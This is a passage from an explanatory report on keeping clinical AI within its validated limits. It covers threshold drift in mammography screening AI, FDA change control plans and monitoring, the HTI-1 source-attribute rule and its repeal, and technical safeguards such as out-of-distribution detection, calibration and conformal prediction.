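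Gigiu (2025) argues in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* that the standards are written for predictable software and give no guidance on how a safety case should deal with a model whose performance drifts. That criticism is fair, but even a model that always gives the same answer to the same image will drift if the images change. Gigiu proposes adding explanations of the model's outputs to the hazard log and safety case, such as maps of the image regions that influenced a score, and checking whether they change over time. This could reveal that a model has begun to rely on the wrong part of an image. It might not reveal a bad threshold, because the scores could be based on the right regions and still be too high. A weekly count of recalls would detect that problem more directly and take less work.

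### Local validation before go-live

Before clinicians rely on the software, hospitals can test it on stored local cases with known outcomes, then run it silently on live cases and compare its results with clinicians' decisions. Kelly and colleagues did both with the Google system. They used historical images, mostly from 2016, to set a threshold for each of two London screening services, then ran the system silently at 12 sites in the winter of 2023–24. They wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first human reader's.

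After about two weeks, they reviewed the recall rates and found them far too high. They adjusted the thresholds using the new data.

| Service and period | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, initial threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 |
| Service 1, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Service 2, initial threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 |
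| Service 2, adjusted threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.3 |

The adjustment worked at the first service but left the second well outside the target. The number of cases and the share with cancer varied from week to week, which makes it hard to set a threshold from a few weeks of data.

The AUC was 0.98 on both the stored and the live images, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have found nothing wrong. The AI still ranked the images well, but too many of them scored above the threshold.

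The system read 3,678 cases before the researchers changed the thresholds. The recall rates imply that it flagged about 440 of these women, while the first readers flagged about 175. In normal use, many of the extra cases would have gone to the readers who settle disagreements. No woman's care changed, because the AI's results did not influence any decisions. The research team discovered the problem from its recall figures, and radiologists at an ordinary hospital would have needed someone to check those figures for them.

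The test on stored images did not prevent this because the images were too old. Kelly and colleagues point to the new Selenia Dimensions machines, a different mix of patients, and human readers who had become better at not flagging healthy women. A hospital should therefore test on recent images from its current machines, and still plan a silent period.

### How a limit goes out of date

A limit that was correct at first can become outdated. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases used for testing and those the system now receives, can begin with a change that seems unrelated to AI.

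This happened in a test of Mia, a commercial mammography system, on 55,916 screening examinations from Grampian in northeast Scotland, dated April 2016 to March 2019. Nobody had previously evaluated Mia on that model of X-ray machine, and at the maker's standard threshold it would have recalled 48% of the women, compared with 5% for the human service. The maker then set a local threshold, which lowered the monthly recall rate to between 8% and 13%, but on four of the five machines the rate later jumped to between 24% and 39%.

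The researchers read the technical data stored with the images and found that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate had stayed almost the same. With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia had an overall recall rate of 13% and still flagged 91% of the cancers that screening had found.

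Researchers discovered the jump only when they analyzed stored images after the upgrade. Human readers had made all the real decisions, so no patient was affected. If Mia had been in use, its maker would have had no update to announce, so a warning would have had to come from the X-ray manufacturer or the hospital's equipment staff, who had no particular reason to think that an AI product depended on version 1.7.

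Like software versions, the way a mammogram is acquired can affect AI performance. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) evaluates 11 AI models and radiologists against seven factors, including X-ray exposure, compression force and the size of the paddle that holds the breast. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that these factors affected both.

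Changes in clinical practice can have the same effect. The Duke mortality model, for example, uses missing tests as a clue to how ill a patient seemed. If the hospital began testing everyone on arrival, the model would lose that clue even though the patients were just as ill as before. Comparisons with clinicians also go out of date, so a claim that software is "no worse than a first reader" needs retesting when the readers improve.

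### Updates that the maker plans in advance

Makers also change their own models. In the United States, a significant change to a device can require a new application to the FDA, which discourages small improvements. To reduce this burden, a maker can include a predetermined change control plan in an application and get specified future changes approved in advance. The maker can then release those changes without applying again (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A change outside the plan may still need a new application.

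Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, writes that a plan contains the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. A plan for mammography software might allow the maker to add a threshold for a new X-ray machine. It would specify how many cancers the test must include, the lowest acceptable sensitivity, and what happens if the new threshold fails.

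Finding enough cancers to set a new threshold could be the hardest part. In Grampian, the maker needed 35 extra positive cases to set a stable threshold for the upgraded machines, because too few cancers had appeared since the upgrade. About 0.8% of women there had a cancer found at screening, so a service would need to screen roughly 4,400 women to find 35. A plan could allow a temporary threshold based on the recall rate, which can be measured with far fewer women. This is reasonable only if the AI still ranks the images correctly, and the recall rate cannot show whether it does.

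The maker's duty to inform users depends partly on the device's predetermined change control plan. US law lets the FDA require a plan to include labeling for safe use as the device changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that labeling state that the device has such a plan and describe changes as the maker introduces them. The maker could still put this information in a revised manual or a version history that only the engineer opens, so a radiologist might not see a message on the day of the update.

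A useful notice would let the hospital decide whether to install the update. "Version 1.3 includes performance improvements" gives it nothing to act on. A better notice for an imaginary update might read:

> Version 1.3 changes the recall threshold for the Selenia Dimensions. Your local test results for version 1.2 no longer apply to this machine. Run version 1.3 silently on your own cases before using it. Version 1.2 will remain available for 90 days.

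A hospital cannot test an update locally if the maker installs it everywhere overnight. Models that keep learning after installation make local testing even harder. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international group of device regulators, notes that adaptive models and generative AI may need additional considerations.

### Monitoring, safety notices and recalls

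Monitoring after go-live has to detect unannounced changes. *Before the Clinic* (2025) recommends recording inputs, predictions and true outcomes, tracking accuracy and calibration, and watching for data that differ from the training data. Some of these signals take much longer to appear than others. A new software version appears in the first image file after an upgrade, and an unusual recall rate can be detected within a few hundred screens. A missed cancer may not be found until the woman's next screening visit, which in the UK is three years later.

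The recall rate is therefore the most practical early warning, but it can stay the same during a serious failure. This would happen if the AI began to miss one type of cancer and flagged an equal number of additional healthy women.

Small groups take much longer to monitor. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. They found 73 in 9,266 London cases over about two months. At that rate, finding 150 cancers would take about 19,000 screens, and the two services would need more than three years to find that many in a group that makes up a tenth of the women. Pooling results nationally would be much faster, and Kelly and colleagues call for central oversight of this kind of monitoring.

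Monitoring also needs a rule about when to act. The 2-point limit in London was useful because the team had chosen it in advance. A hospital could investigate at a similar gap and authorize its safety officer to switch the AI off at a larger one, without waiting for the maker.

The FDA notes in its draft guidance on AI devices that separate reporting rules apply when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. US hospitals must report such deaths to the agency and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. A maker that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must generally tell the FDA within 10 working days. In Britain and the EU, makers send customers a field safety notice describing the problem and what to do. A software recall often means installing a corrected version rather than withdrawing the product.

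These rules work best when someone can identify a faulty product. In Grampian, the upgraded X-ray machines still produced images that people could read, and Mia processed them as before. Each company could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to recall. The hospital is the only party that sees both products together, so its hazard log needs to cover the connection between them.

After correcting the threshold, a hospital still has to decide what to do about the patients it screened earlier. If the scores had fallen instead of risen, the AI might have missed cancers for months before anyone noticed. A hospital that logged the machine's software version with every score could list the women screened since the upgrade and ask a radiologist to reread their images. Without that log, it would have to reread everyone's images or guess which women were affected.

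## Whether clinicians open the documentation

Even if makers, regulators and hospitals all do their part, a tool's limits go unread unless someone opens the document that contains them. The largest test of whether anyone does was a US rule called HTI-1. From January 1, 2025, it required developers of certified health-record software to give users access to 31 items of information, called source attributes, about each predictive tool the developers supplied.

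The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, wrote the rule and runs the certification program. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programs. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, certified software supports the care provided by 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of hospitals.

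### The 31 source attributes

HTI-1 covered both clinical and administrative tools. ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), a guide for clinicians, gives examples such as models that predict sepsis, readmission or missed appointments, and language models that write clinical notes. The regulation sorts the 31 attributes into nine groups. ONC's *DSI Resource Guide* (2024) lists the attributes in an appendix.

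| Group | Number | What the attributes cover |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who funded it, what it returns, and whether that is a prediction, a recommendation or something else |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| Cautioned out-of-scope use | 2 | Tasks, situations and populations to avoid; known risks and limitations |
| Development data | 4 | Which patients the data included and excluded, whether inputs included items such as race or age, how representative the data were, and how well they match the intended setting |
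| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where the test took place, who ran it, how, and on what population |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in the developer's test data and in outside data; studies of the tool's effect on outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often someone checks validity and fairness, and the results in local data |
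| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance |

The out-of-scope attributes, like CHAI's template, did not separate harmful uses from untested ones. Developers could also enter "unknown" for some attributes. ONC told clinicians to treat missing information as a signal about the tool's quality.

ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) explains that developers of record software had to fill in the attributes only for tools they supplied themselves. For tools a hospital had built or bought elsewhere, the software only had to provide the fields, so a clinician who opened the page for a purchased sepsis model could find all 31 empty.

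### How a user reached them

ONC let each customer decide who could see the source attributes, and where and when, but did not require anyone to read them. Its guide advised clinicians to ask their leadership and software developers to show them the attributes, and to make sure their organization gave them access.

Oracle's instructions, *DSI Reference Library*, for example, describe a central place in the record system where, once the hospital had configured it, users could review the attributes, send feedback and update details. Sevocity's instructions for a smaller record system, *Predictive DSI*, describe a feature for clinic administrators, who opened the clinic's preferences, chose a predictive tool and edited its attributes under tabs such as "Purpose" and "Population".

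Both designs suit someone who is setting up or reviewing a tool, but they are much less convenient for a doctor who has just received a sepsis alert and has other patients waiting. That doctor would need to have access, know the page existed, find it, and work out which of 31 entries mattered for this patient. Low readership among doctors could result from a failure at any of these steps, so it would not necessarily mean they had no use for the information.

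### The forecast

ONC expected large benefits when it adopted HTI-1 in January 2024. It reasoned that hospitals with better information would choose and use more accurate tools, which would improve care and save money. It worked through two examples, sepsis detection and hospital admissions that good outpatient care could prevent. For sepsis, it estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from wider use of more sensitive models.

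For the sepsis estimate to hold, a hospital had to read the attributes, recognize that its model was weak, find and install a better one, and treat patients sooner as a result. Most of that work falls to the people who choose software, so the estimate did not depend mainly on doctors reading documentation at the bedside.

### The repeal

ONC, then also called ASTP/ONC, proposed removing the attributes on December 29, 2025, in a package known as HTI-5. It released the final rule on October 26, 2026, and published it two days later. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, except for three of the rule's instructions, which take effect on January 1, 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule, gives December 28 for the removal of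 the attributes, which fits ONC's proposal to remove them as soon as the rule took effect. The attributes therefore remain mandatory until late December 2026, and the requirement will have lasted just under two years.

HTI-5 also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 intact. ONC had proposed removing 34, so it dropped many of its plans, but it kept the plan to end the risk-management duty.

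The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole package. It assumes net savings of $108.1 million every year forever, discounted at 7% a year ($108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1,544 million). Comparing it with the $3 billion sepsis forecast can't show whether the attributes were worth having, because the saving covers many unrelated requirements with no time limit and the forecast is the upper estimate for one disease over ten years.

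### The agency's case

The agency gave its reasons in the proposed rule, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). Developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes while treating patients. It knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified an attribute. It also knew of no public evidence that the requirement had improved care, for example by leading a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that its original assumption, that hospitals and clinicians would find the information valuable, "was incorrect".

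The agency also accepted a complaint that the requirements were unfair to record-software developers, who had to publish the attributes while technology companies selling similar tools outside the certification program did not. It added that the requirements burdened innovation and that removing them would comply with a January 2025 executive order on AI.

The claim about clinicians' time is plausible. The Dutch clinicians described earlier, who had volunteered for interviews about AI documentation, expected disclaimers to go unread. But the agency supports the claim by citing a letter from the EHR Association, the trade group of the companies that had to do the work. When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that the agency had adopted a number of its recommendations. Its members run the software, so they are well placed to know how customers use it. But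 they also had a financial reason to report that customers did not use the attributes, and usage counts from their own systems would have been much better evidence than a general statement.

### What the lack of evidence shows

The agency's statement implies that it knew of no published access log, a computer's record of who opened which page. The section of its proposal on the attributes contains no usage counts. Such counts are feasible, because the proposal includes them for another function, which helps clinicians merge outside records into a patient's chart. Epic's customers had used that function to reconcile 66 million medications, according to Epic's published test results for 2024.

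HTI-1 did little to establish how often clinicians open the documentation. It required certified software to let clinicians give feedback on simple rule-based alerts, and to let hospitals export that feedback with the action taken, the user and the date. ONC's guide for clinicians describes no equivalent record of who opened the source attributes.

A lack of public evidence that hospitals used the attributes is informative only if such use would probably have become public. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that some hospitals used the attributes in a meaningful way. If such use had a 90% chance of producing public evidence within a year, finding none would lower the observer's estimate to 9%. If it had only a 10% chance, the estimate would fall just to 47%.

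The true figure is probably closer to the second case. Hospitals seldom announce that a committee has read a document or decided against a product. Researchers who wanted to study the attributes would have had to collect data during 2025, analyze them and publish the results before the agency finished its proposal in December. In the agency's favor, developers could not legally stop customers from discussing the attributes in public, so any hospital that had used them to catch a bad model was free to say so.

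A year is also very short for testing the $3 billion forecast. Hospitals that already used a sepsis model in 2024 had no particular reason to reconsider it in 2025. Many were still using version 1 of Epic's sepsis model about three years after version 2 came out, so savings from better choices are unlikely to appear within months.

The agency therefore showed that the benefits were unproven, which is a legitimate criticism of a rule that relied on such a large forecast. Supporters of a mandate should eventually have to show that it works. But the evidence does not show that the original assumption was wrong. The agency could have tested that assumption by asking the largest developers for a year of access counts before deciding.

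### Bedside readers and committee readers

In *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026), the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) disagrees with the agency about who the documentation is for. AMIA, which represents more than 6,000 health information specialists, argues that transparency mainly serves the groups in a health system that evaluate AI, not individual clinicians at the point of care. Those groups request model cards from current and prospective suppliers, and use the cards to choose products and to advise staff on how to use those products.

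This is consistent with the experience of the 15 health systems at CHAI's meeting, which spent much of their evaluation time trying to get missing documents and so presumably read the ones they received. However, they had chosen to attend a meeting about AI transparency, so other hospitals may be less diligent.

AMIA's argument does not fully answer the agency's statement, which covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses. AMIA does not say how many committees opened the source attributes in their own record software. A committee could easily have read the same information in a file the supplier emailed, and the record software would not have logged that.

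Even a good access log could understate the effect of committee reading. Suppose 1,000 people at a hospital can open the attributes, and only the ten members of the AI committee do so, once each. The log would show that 1% of users had looked, but if the committee then raised the alert threshold or switched the tool off, its reading would affect every patient the tool scored. The share of users who open the attributes is therefore a poor measure of whether the documentation protects patients, although it is a reasonable measure of whether it informs bedside decisions.

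AMIA also objected to the timing. Developers had until the end of 2024 to update their software, which left less than a year of experience before the proposal. AMIA argued that repeal would save only the cost of maintenance, because developers had already paid for the initial work. It also asked the agency which literature review or evaluation methods supported its finding of "no publicly available evidence", and how it had monitored whether the requirements worked.

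AMIA also reports that its physician members would distrust a tool if they could not see how its developer had trained it, even though they might not always look. On this view, the attributes are useful partly because anyone can check them. A developer who must publish an external test result, or admit to having none, has a reason to run the test even if few people read the result. This argument is sensible, but it also needs evidence, such as an increase in external testing after January 2025.

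### California's evidence from hospitals

The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the repeal, citing evidence from its own inquiry, which the state's attorney general began in August 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned relied on their suppliers' assurances that tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the models worked, because suppliers treated the details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data, but they did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

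These findings show that hospitals lacked the kind of information the attributes contain. They are weaker evidence that hospitals used the attributes once they had them, because the inquiry began more than two years before the requirement took effect. The letter says providers affirmed that understandable information from suppliers is important, but it gives no example of a hospital changing a decision after reading an attribute.

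California's legal argument does not depend on how many people read the attributes. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health care. Its regulations require providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. The attributes included a list of such inputs. Without that list, a hospital must still try to identify these tools, but has to get the information from the supplier some other way. One compliance officer might need to check the list only once per tool, so a low access count would not show that the list was useless.

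In its letter, California also responded to the complaint about uneven rules. Nearly all nonfederal acute-care hospitals use certified software, so a standard for that software influences the whole market even though it does not bind every company. California argued that the agency should help clinicians who find the attributes hard to use by improving the attributes, not abolishing them. Layered documents like those described earlier would have been one way to improve them.

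### The agency's reply

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on this part of the proposal opposed removal, and some pointed out that the real readers of the model cards were governance, purchasing and safety teams. The agency acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead with the removal. In Nonalgorithmic's summary, the agency reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

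The first reason does not address the commenters' argument, since they had largely conceded that clinicians rarely read the documentation at the bedside. The third leaves a gap, because FDA device review does not cover many of these tools, and AMIA had warned that recent FDA guidance narrowed that coverage further. The nondiscrimination rule does not fill the gap, because a model can miss two thirds of sepsis cases equally often in every patient group.

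The cost argument is harder to judge. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the whole package as a way to reduce developers' burden and increase competition. A small company might well find it expensive to research and update 31 attributes. But without a separate cost figure for the attributes, nobody can tell whether a shorter list would have given hospitals most of the benefit for much less money.

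### What surveys say about reading

Surveys find strong interest in AI documentation. AMIA cites an American Medical Association survey, published in February 2025, in which 78% of physicians said information about how an AI tool's performance is monitored would be useful, and 72% said the same of performance and validation data. California cites a March 2025 CHAI survey with more than 150 responses, in which about 90% of respondents rated AI transparency as important.

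Neither survey measured whether clinicians read the documentation. It is easy to say in a survey that information would be useful, but reading it takes time away from patients. CHAI also surveyed its own members, who joined an organization that promotes transparency and include technology companies and academics as well as health systems. The surveys and the developers' account can both be right, because a doctor may want somebody to check the validation data without planning to do it themselves.

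### Drug warnings as an analogy

Older research on drug warnings measured what doctors did rather than what they said. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients who had certain conditions or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the drug's boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. Smalley and colleagues (JAMA, 2000) compared prescribing at three sites in the year before and the year after. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell from 26% to 24% at one site, from 30% to 28% at another and from 60% to 58% at the third.

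Doctors follow some boxed warnings much better than others. In a 2006 study of ten US health plans, Wagner and colleagues found that doctors almost never prescribed either of the two heart-rhythm drugs they examined with a drug its warning prohibited. But when a warning called for a laboratory test before treatment, about half of the patients starting the drug had no record of one. This may be because a pharmacy computer can catch a forbidden combination, while a doctor or nurse has to remember to order a test.

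These studies are only an analogy for AI documentation, and they measure whether doctors followed warnings, not whether they read them. A doctor may have read the cisapride warning and decided that the patient needed the drug anyway. AI documentation probably has less effect than a boxed warning, which is short, concerns a known danger and reaches doctors through several channels. The source attributes were long, mostly described how a developer had built and tested a model, and were on a page that the hospital might not have made available. If a boxed warning and a letter changed cisapride prescribing by only two percentage points, a page of attributes is unlikely to change many bedside decisions by itself.

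### After December 28

Hospitals can still get the same information by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and require a new set with every model update. A large health system can insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. AMIA also warns that developers could charge extra for features that certification used to guarantee, which smaller organizations might not be able to afford.

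A hospital's contract could improve on the rule by requiring the supplier to log who opens the documentation, by role. The hospital could also record any decision that followed, such as a changed threshold or a rejected product. If a few dozen hospitals pooled these records, they would have better evidence about who reads AI documentation than the agency had when it proposed the repeal.

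## Scope checks and uncertainty shown with each prediction

Software can apply a system's limits to each patient, which helps clinicians who never open the documentation. Before showing a result, it can check that the patient and the data fall within the validated scope. It can also show how uncertain the result is, or withhold it. Each safeguard makes its own errors, which testers need to measure.

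### Rules that warn or block

The simplest safeguard is a written rule that the software checks against the patient's record. Kang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box AI*, note that the rule-based medical programs of earlier decades specified when each conclusion was valid. Developers can add similar rules that the software checks before it runs a machine-learning model.

| Check | Example of a failure | Reasonable response |
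|---|---|---|
| Age | A 35-year-old with COPD, when the model's target group starts at 40 | Warn: "not tested at this age" |
| Diagnosis | A smoker with a cough but no COPD diagnosis | Block, because the model cannot show whether he has COPD |
| Impossible value | A creatinine of 88 in a field that expects US units | Block, and ask staff to check the unit |
| Missing inputs | No laboratory results for the Duke mortality model | Withhold a low score but show a high one |
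| Image quality | A blurred photograph of the retina | Ask the operator to take another |

Blocking a prediction makes sense when it would probably mislead, as with a contraindication. A warning is better when the patient is merely outside the group the model was tested on, since the score may still help a clinician who knows about that limit. Staff also need a way to correct the record or override a block, because a mistyped date of birth could otherwise deny a patient a useful result.

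The missing-inputs rule withholds only low scores because gaps in the data made the Duke model miss more deaths without adding false alarms.

As with breast implants in the mammography example, the record may not contain the information needed to apply a rule. If a doctor mentioned COPD only in a letter, software that looks for a diagnosis code would wrongly exclude the patient. The software could ask the clinician instead, but only when the answer determines whether a score appears, because people tend to dismiss questions that appear too often.

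### A device that can return no result

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. The FDA authorized it in April 2018 to give a result without a doctor reading the images. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the agency's decision summary. The device is for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it works with one camera, the Topcon NW400.

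An operator takes two photographs of each eye, and the software checks their quality before it looks for disease. If the photographs fail, the software gives feedback and the operator tries again. The final output is one of three: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient quality. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists the same three outputs for a later version.

In the trial that led to authorization, about 65% of participants completed the photographs without a retry, and nearly a quarter needed eye drops to widen their pupils. Of the 857 people for whom experts had established the true diagnosis, 38 (4%) got "insufficient quality" instead of a result. Ten of those 38 (26%) had more than mild retinopathy, about the same share as among people who received a result. A missing result therefore doesn't suggest that a patient is healthy, and the label's instructions are to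 retest or refer such patients immediately.

That instruction affects how many cases the clinic finds. The trial's figures imply that 208 of the participants whose diagnosis was known had the disease, and the software flagged 173 of them. If a clinic also refers everyone without a result, 183 of the 208 (88%) reach a specialist. If it treats "insufficient quality" as a negative result, only 173 (83%) do.

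Clinics may also see many more failures than the trial did. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* reports that IDx-DR returned "insufficient quality" for 209 of 1,350 patients (15%). The researchers left those patients out of the accuracy analysis, so the study cannot show how many had disease. A clinic that had planned for the trial's 4% would have almost four times as many patients to retest or refer as expected. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of retinal AI in use, found that systems generally rejected 3% to 24% of images. In one study, the AI rejected 36% and the ophthalmologist 16%.

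A quality check can also be too lenient. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders could not read the images from 50 of 686 eyes. The AI rejected only four of the 50 and gave results for the rest. Twenty-one of the 50 eyes had cataracts, which cloud the view of the retina, and the AI accepted all of them.

Giving a result for a high share of patients is therefore not enough to show that a device is better. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer device, AEYE-DS, gave a result for more than 99% of trial participants. Operators could make up to six attempts, using eye drops after the third. The device's sensitivity was 92% to 93%, so it did not reach this rate by being less accurate overall. Several of the researchers work for the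 device's maker, and independent results from ordinary clinics would be more convincing.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Rules catch only the problems that someone anticipated. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that photographs of the outside of the eye, or even chest X-rays, can enter a retinal screening system by mistake. Without a check, the software may still return a probability of eye disease for these images.

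A statistical detector estimates how much a new input differs from the development data. In one common design, a neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the developer records the average and spread of these numbers for the development images. The detector measures how far a new image lies from that average and flags it if the distance exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also flags more ordinary ones.

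*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images among tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans. The hardest tests used unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, such as a different type of tumor. The researchers set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images, so 5% caused false alarms. On average, the best detector missed 12% of the unfamiliar images and the runner-up missed 49%. A detector that relied on the classifier's highest probability missed 92%.

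Even the best detector would produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar images were rare. If 10 of every 1,000 images were unfamiliar, the detector would catch about nine of them but also flag about 50 familiar images, so roughly 85% of its flags would be false. A hospital could accept this many false flags if a technician can check each one in seconds, but not if each flag cancels a scan result.

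The 12% miss rate may also be too optimistic. The method's developers tune it with examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, but a hospital has no examples of problems it has not yet encountered. Gutbrod and colleagues also found that the method mainly detected changes in equipment and image appearance. It was much worse at detecting a different tumor type imaged with the same scanner at the same institution. This is worrying because staff could notice a new scanner without software.

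Easy tests can hide such weaknesses. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a filter tested on 50 brain MRI scans and 50 other images, including ordinary photographs. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test it on brain CT scans or corrupted MRI scans. A technician would recognize a photograph at once, so the filter would be most useful on these untested cases.

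### Why a model can be confident and wrong

A predicted risk of 50% can describe two different situations. In one, the developers had records of thousands of similar patients, half of whom developed the condition. The available measurements cannot distinguish patients who will develop it from those who will not, and statisticians call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric. Records from more patients would not reduce this uncertainty, although another test on this patient might.

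Alternatively, the development data may have included almost no similar patients, so that a different sample would have produced a prediction of 20% or 80%. More data would reduce this epistemic uncertainty. Developers can estimate part of it by training several models on different samples and comparing their predictions. The clinician sees the same number in both situations but should respond differently, by considering another test in the first and giving the score little weight in the second.

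Outside the validated scope, epistemic uncertainty is usually high, yet the model may give a probability close to 0% or 100%. Suppose that a model calculates the risk of kidney disease from creatinine alone, using the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 2 × creatinine)).

A creatinine of 1 mg/dL, the US unit, gives a risk of 12%. If the hospital sends the same result in µmol/L, the British unit, the value becomes 88 and the risk rounds to 100%. The developers fitted the formula to values of perhaps 0.5 to 10 mg/dL, but the risk it gives keeps rising with values above that range.

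Classifiers must also divide 100% among the labels they have, even when none is correct. Gutbrod and colleagues trained one to name surgical instruments in gallbladder operations. When it labeled familiar images "grasper", it gave that label an average probability of 79%. They then tested it on images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs, for which it had no correct label. When it labeled these images "grasper", the average was 94%. A high probability is therefore not evidence that the input is within scope.

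### Checking and correcting probabilities

Within the validated scope, testers can check whether probabilities are calibrated. They group patients by predicted risk and compare the average prediction in each group with the share who had the condition. The figures below are invented.

| Average predicted risk | Patients | Patients with the condition | Observed risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 90 | 15% | 5 points |
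| 30% | 300 | 90 | 30% | 0 points |
| 70% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 30 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each group. Here it is only 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 6 percentage points, or 0.06, even though predictions are 30 points too high for the patients whom doctors would be most likely to treat. Testers should therefore publish the whole table or a graph of it, with the number of patients in each group.

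Developers can correct the probabilities without retraining the model, using data from other patients whose outcomes they know. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts the model's scores into probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a stepped curve that never decreases. In the example, a correction would lower predictions of 70% to about 40%. Platt scaling leaves the order of patients unchanged, and isotonic regression can change it only by creating ties, so neither does much to help a model that cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

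Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, tested two calibration corrections, isotonic regression and Platt scaling, on five models for chronic kidney disease developed from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in India. On test patients from that hospital, isotonic regression reduced one model's calibration error from 0.345 to 0.022, but Platt scaling raised another's from 0.031 to 0.307. Developers therefore need a further group of patients to check that the correction worked.

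The best version of each model then failed on 97 patients from a Boston hospital, with calibration errors of 0.68 to 0.76. The test was unusually harsh because the disease affected 62.5% of the Indian patients but 24% of the Boston ones, and because seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from India. The size of the errors is therefore weak evidence of how a well-designed product would perform, but the result does show that calibration at one hospital doesn't guarantee calibration at another.

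### Prediction sets worked by hand

Conformal prediction can supplement a probability with a prediction set, which is a list of diagnoses that the clinician should keep in mind. Developers can add the method to almost any model. With 99 calibration patients and a target of 90%, it works as follows.

1. Take 99 patients with known diagnoses whose records the developers did not use to train the model.
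2. Give each patient a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The position of the cutoff is (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were true. Include every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

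If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. Three breathless patients might then get these sets:

| Pneumonia | Heart failure | Lung clot | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 5% | Pneumonia |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| 38% | 34% | 28% | All three |

*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains why this works. If the new patient resembles the 99 earlier ones, the score for the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions in the ranking. In 90 of those positions, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the set contains the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model will produce larger and less useful sets.

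The same method gives an interval when the model predicts a number. If a model predicts blood pressure and the 90th smallest error among the 99 patients is 8 units, the interval runs from 8 below the prediction to 8 above it.

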